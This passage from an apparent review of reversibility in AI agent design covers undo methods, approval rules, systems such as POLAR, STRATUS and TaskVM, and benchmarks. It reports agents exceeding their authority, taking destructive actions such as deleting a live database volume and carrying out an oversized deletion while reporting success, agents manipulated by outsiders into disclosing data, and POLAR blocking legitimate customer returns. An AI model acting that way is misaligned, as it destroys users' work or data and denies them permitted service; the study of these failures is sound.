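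Some of the differences came from facts about a particular workplace, such as who had permission to restore a file. Others came from choices about which effects to include in the rating. If a change to a shared calendar also sends a notification, the registry's rating covers only the change, while a reviewer could reasonably count the notification as a disclosure. Two people who know exactly which messages the calendar will send can still classify the change differently. Such cases count against the premise that reversibility is simply a fact about the world.

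### How often the agent would have to ask

To measure how much the classes would interrupt people, Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 2,158 recorded runs of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Nothing was wrong in 1,209 of the runs. In others, an outsider had manipulated the agent, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29 of these. The table compares four rules for when the agent must ask.

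| The agent asks before | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions stopped, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| only the most severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| any action that writes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| R2 to R4 actions, with web visits treated as reading | 1,891 | 18 |
| R2 to R4 actions, with web visits treated as possible disclosure | 1,904 | 29 |

The classes hardly reduced the number of requests. When web visits counted as ordinary reading, using five classes led to four fewer requests out of 1,895 than a rule that only separates reading from writing, and stopped the same number of harmful actions. The improvement from 18 to 29 came entirely from recognising that an agent that has read private data can reveal it by visiting a web page. This is useful for preventing disclosure but has little to do with telling restorable changes from permanent ones.

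With the last rule, the agent would have asked for approval before more than one in five of its 8,761 actions in the harmless runs. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Saving files before changing them removed only one request. These figures are projections from recordings, and nobody answered the requests, so they can't show how often people would have refused or whether they would have started approving everything without looking.

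### When restoring a file destroys someone's work

Even an exact restoration can do damage. In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. A program saved a copy of the file before the agent edited it, and in some cases a colleague edited the file afterwards. The simplest method restores the whole saved copy. A more careful one restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. A *three-way merge* compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's changes.

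| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

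The results were the same for all four versions of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings. A similar problem occurred in a database when the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but erased the new row.

By the definitions used for robots, restoring the saved copy is a complete success, since the file is exactly as it was before the agent acted. But restoring the file exactly also deletes the colleague's paragraph. To avoid this, an agent needs to know which changes are its own and undo only those. When both people have changed the same line, comparing versions can't show which wording they want, and the two careful methods leave the decision to a person.

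The problem grows when many agents work at once. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving every task an identifier that follows it through each system it touches. A program could then cancel one task by reversing only the changes marked with that task's identifier. It would restore a saved version where one exists and otherwise take an action that offsets the change. The proposal doesn't settle when a program should roll back a task and when it should let the agent repair what it has done.

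Other undo methods worked only in some conditions. Undoing a Git commit (a recorded set of changes) normally restored everything that Waghmare and Sufi measured, but if the user was merging two versions, it lost the markers that record an unfinished merge. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. A single reversibility label for "close tab" would therefore be wrong for some users.

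### Looking for a way back

Designers can use reversibility before an agent acts, after it has made things worse, or when the user changes their mind. POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues that scores compensation separately from true reversal, works before the action. For each kind of task, a person writes a catalogue of how the available tools undo one another. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches the catalogue for a sequence that would reverse it and checks the conditions against the current records. Each step of that sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. A full reversal scores close to 1, compensation scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

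φ(π) = min φ(u), over the steps u in the sequence π

POLAR blocks the action if it finds no sequence or the score is below 0.80. Using the weakest step's score for the whole sequence makes sense if the scores measure how complete a reversal is. If they were probabilities, this method would overstate the sequence's reversibility because small risks add up over several steps, as in the earlier example of ten risky steps.

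Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They measured how often the agent completed its task correctly. POLAR improved the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. It raised the airline score by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models, but lowered it for the two that had done best without POLAR. In the shop, five of the six models did worse with POLAR.

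The blocked actions suggest why. In the shop, POLAR most often stopped agents from returning or exchanging delivered goods, which it classed as having effects outside the system. Customers often want returns and exchanges, and a return undoes a purchase, so a rule meant to protect people from irreversible actions was preventing a kind of reversal.

The airline gains may not come from the search. In one variation, Kang and colleagues removed most of the catalogue, so that POLAR blocked nearly every action that would change a booking. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in a similar test. Weaker models may make so many mistakes that stopping them from changing bookings raises the score. The tests didn't record whether the blocked actions would have done harm.

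STRATUS, a system by Chen and colleagues for repairing faults in cloud services, lets an agent act first. As Kang and colleagues describe it, STRATUS divides a repair into short transactions and keeps a stack of the agent's actions, with the latest on top. It measures the fault's severity, and if a transaction has made things worse, a separate undo agent reverses the actions on the stack. Suppose a repair restarts two servers and changes a setting, and the number of failed requests then rises. STRATUS would undo the changes and could try another repair from the original state.

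This works only for actions that can be undone, and only if the severity measure covers what matters. A repair that reduced failed requests by discarding customers' orders would count as an improvement unless the measure included lost orders. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) recommends rules that allow agents' actions to be rolled back, but notes that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from test systems.

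*Revisable by Design* deals with users who change their minds while an agent is working. Zhai and colleagues divide actions into those that change nothing, reversible ones, compensable ones and irreversible ones. When a new instruction arrives, their method has three steps:

1. The agent looks through its past actions for the earliest compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new instruction.
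2. It goes back to just before that action, reversing or compensating for what it has done since.
3. It makes a new plan from there and keeps all the earlier work.

In one test, an agent was planning an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. The agent kept eight of its steps, compensated for one and replanned the rest. An agent that started over discarded nine steps and then ran out of time.

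In 1,008 simulated runs across five methods, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, about the same as the 3.17 for starting over. It discarded an average of 0.78 steps per run, while starting over discarded 11.41. Carrying on under the new instruction without undoing anything scored 2.78, so in these tests going back improved quality a little, but its main benefit was the work it saved compared with starting over.

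Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". They prove that no method can fully satisfy a new instruction that conflicts with an irreversible action, though the proof follows almost directly from how they classify actions. They call an action compensable if a further action can leave the world acceptable under the new instruction, so the definition already depends on what the user wants. For example, a different hotel may be acceptable to a traveller who moves a trip by a day, but not to someone who had booked the original hotel for a wedding.

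In this method, reversibility preserves option value for the user, who supplies new information about what they want. The agent doesn't need to guess how the plan will change, but it needs someone to watch and speak up.

### What models do when they act

The models in *DelegationBench* took reversibility into account when judging a proposed action, but every one of them asked the user less often when it had to carry out the task itself. One model asked in 47.5 per cent of cases when judging an action and in 4.2 per cent when working with simulated tools. Pochampally also found that presenting the same decision differently could change a model's rate of acting by up to 52.5 percentage points. A test that only asks a model whether it would delete a file is therefore a poor way to predict what the model will do when it has the tools to delete one.

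Clear instructions helped considerably. When a written policy specified what to do, three of the models followed it 97.3 to 100 per cent of the time, with each kind of answer weighted equally. The test cases were short, and the policy plainly applied to them. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, had an instruction about one program and needed to extend it to another.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, says the model still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions", although it behaved better in alignment tests than most earlier Claude models. Pochampally describes AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks drawn from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents exceeded their authority in 10.5 to 26.6 per cent of runs, and did so less often when they asked the user first. Because the tasks came from known failures, these rates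 would overestimate how often this happens in everyday work, and exceeding one's authority doesn't always destroy anything.

A user's request doesn't always make an irreversible action safe. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task whose instructions began with archiving a limited set of items and ended with deleting far more. The change suggested a mistake in the instructions, but the agent carried out the deletion and reported success. In another case, a model published an internal analysis to a mass audience because it was instructed to. An agent that considered only whether someone had requested the action would proceed both times. Considering reversibility as well gives it a reason to check first, since a short question is a minor delay compared with a mistake that nobody can undo.

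### Deciding when to ask a person

Most of these systems use reversibility to decide how much an agent may do alone. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design for company software, sets a strict rule that "every autonomous act must be reversible". The agent can still take an irreversible action, such as sending a letter or paying a bill, if a person tells it to. An absolute veto on irreversible actions would prevent this.

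Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility should not replace limits based on severity or permission. An agent with permission to edit a company's prices could double them all and restore them an hour later. Each edit might look restorable, but customers would have paid the wrong price in the meantime. Under the third requirement, the edits no longer count as R1 once an outsider acts on them. To apply that requirement before editing, the agent would have to know that customers were about to buy.

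*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) combines reversibility checks with a list of what the user wants left alone. Its system, TaskVM, shows the user what an agent should change, what it must preserve and what the applications currently contain. Someone who postpones a meeting can mark a flight booking as fixed, much as Weld and Etzioni's users could write a condition that a softbot must never violate. TaskVM also labels actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible. If a colleague edits the same document, it shows the user the conflict instead of overwriting the edit.

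In a study with 37 people, participants felt more control over recovery and trusted the agent more with TaskVM than with a chat window. Both versions replayed the same actions with the same results, so the extra trust came from the display and would be misplaced if its labels were wrong. Actual recovery has received less study. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) categorized 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and found more attention to storing and retrieving that information than to recovering from errors in it.

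A person asked for approval also needs enough information to decide. The command in the PocketOS case identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers. If the agent had asked Crane whether it could delete that volume to fix a problem in staging, he might have agreed. He would have needed to know that the volume held the live database and that a direct request had no 48-hour window, but the agent had checked neither.
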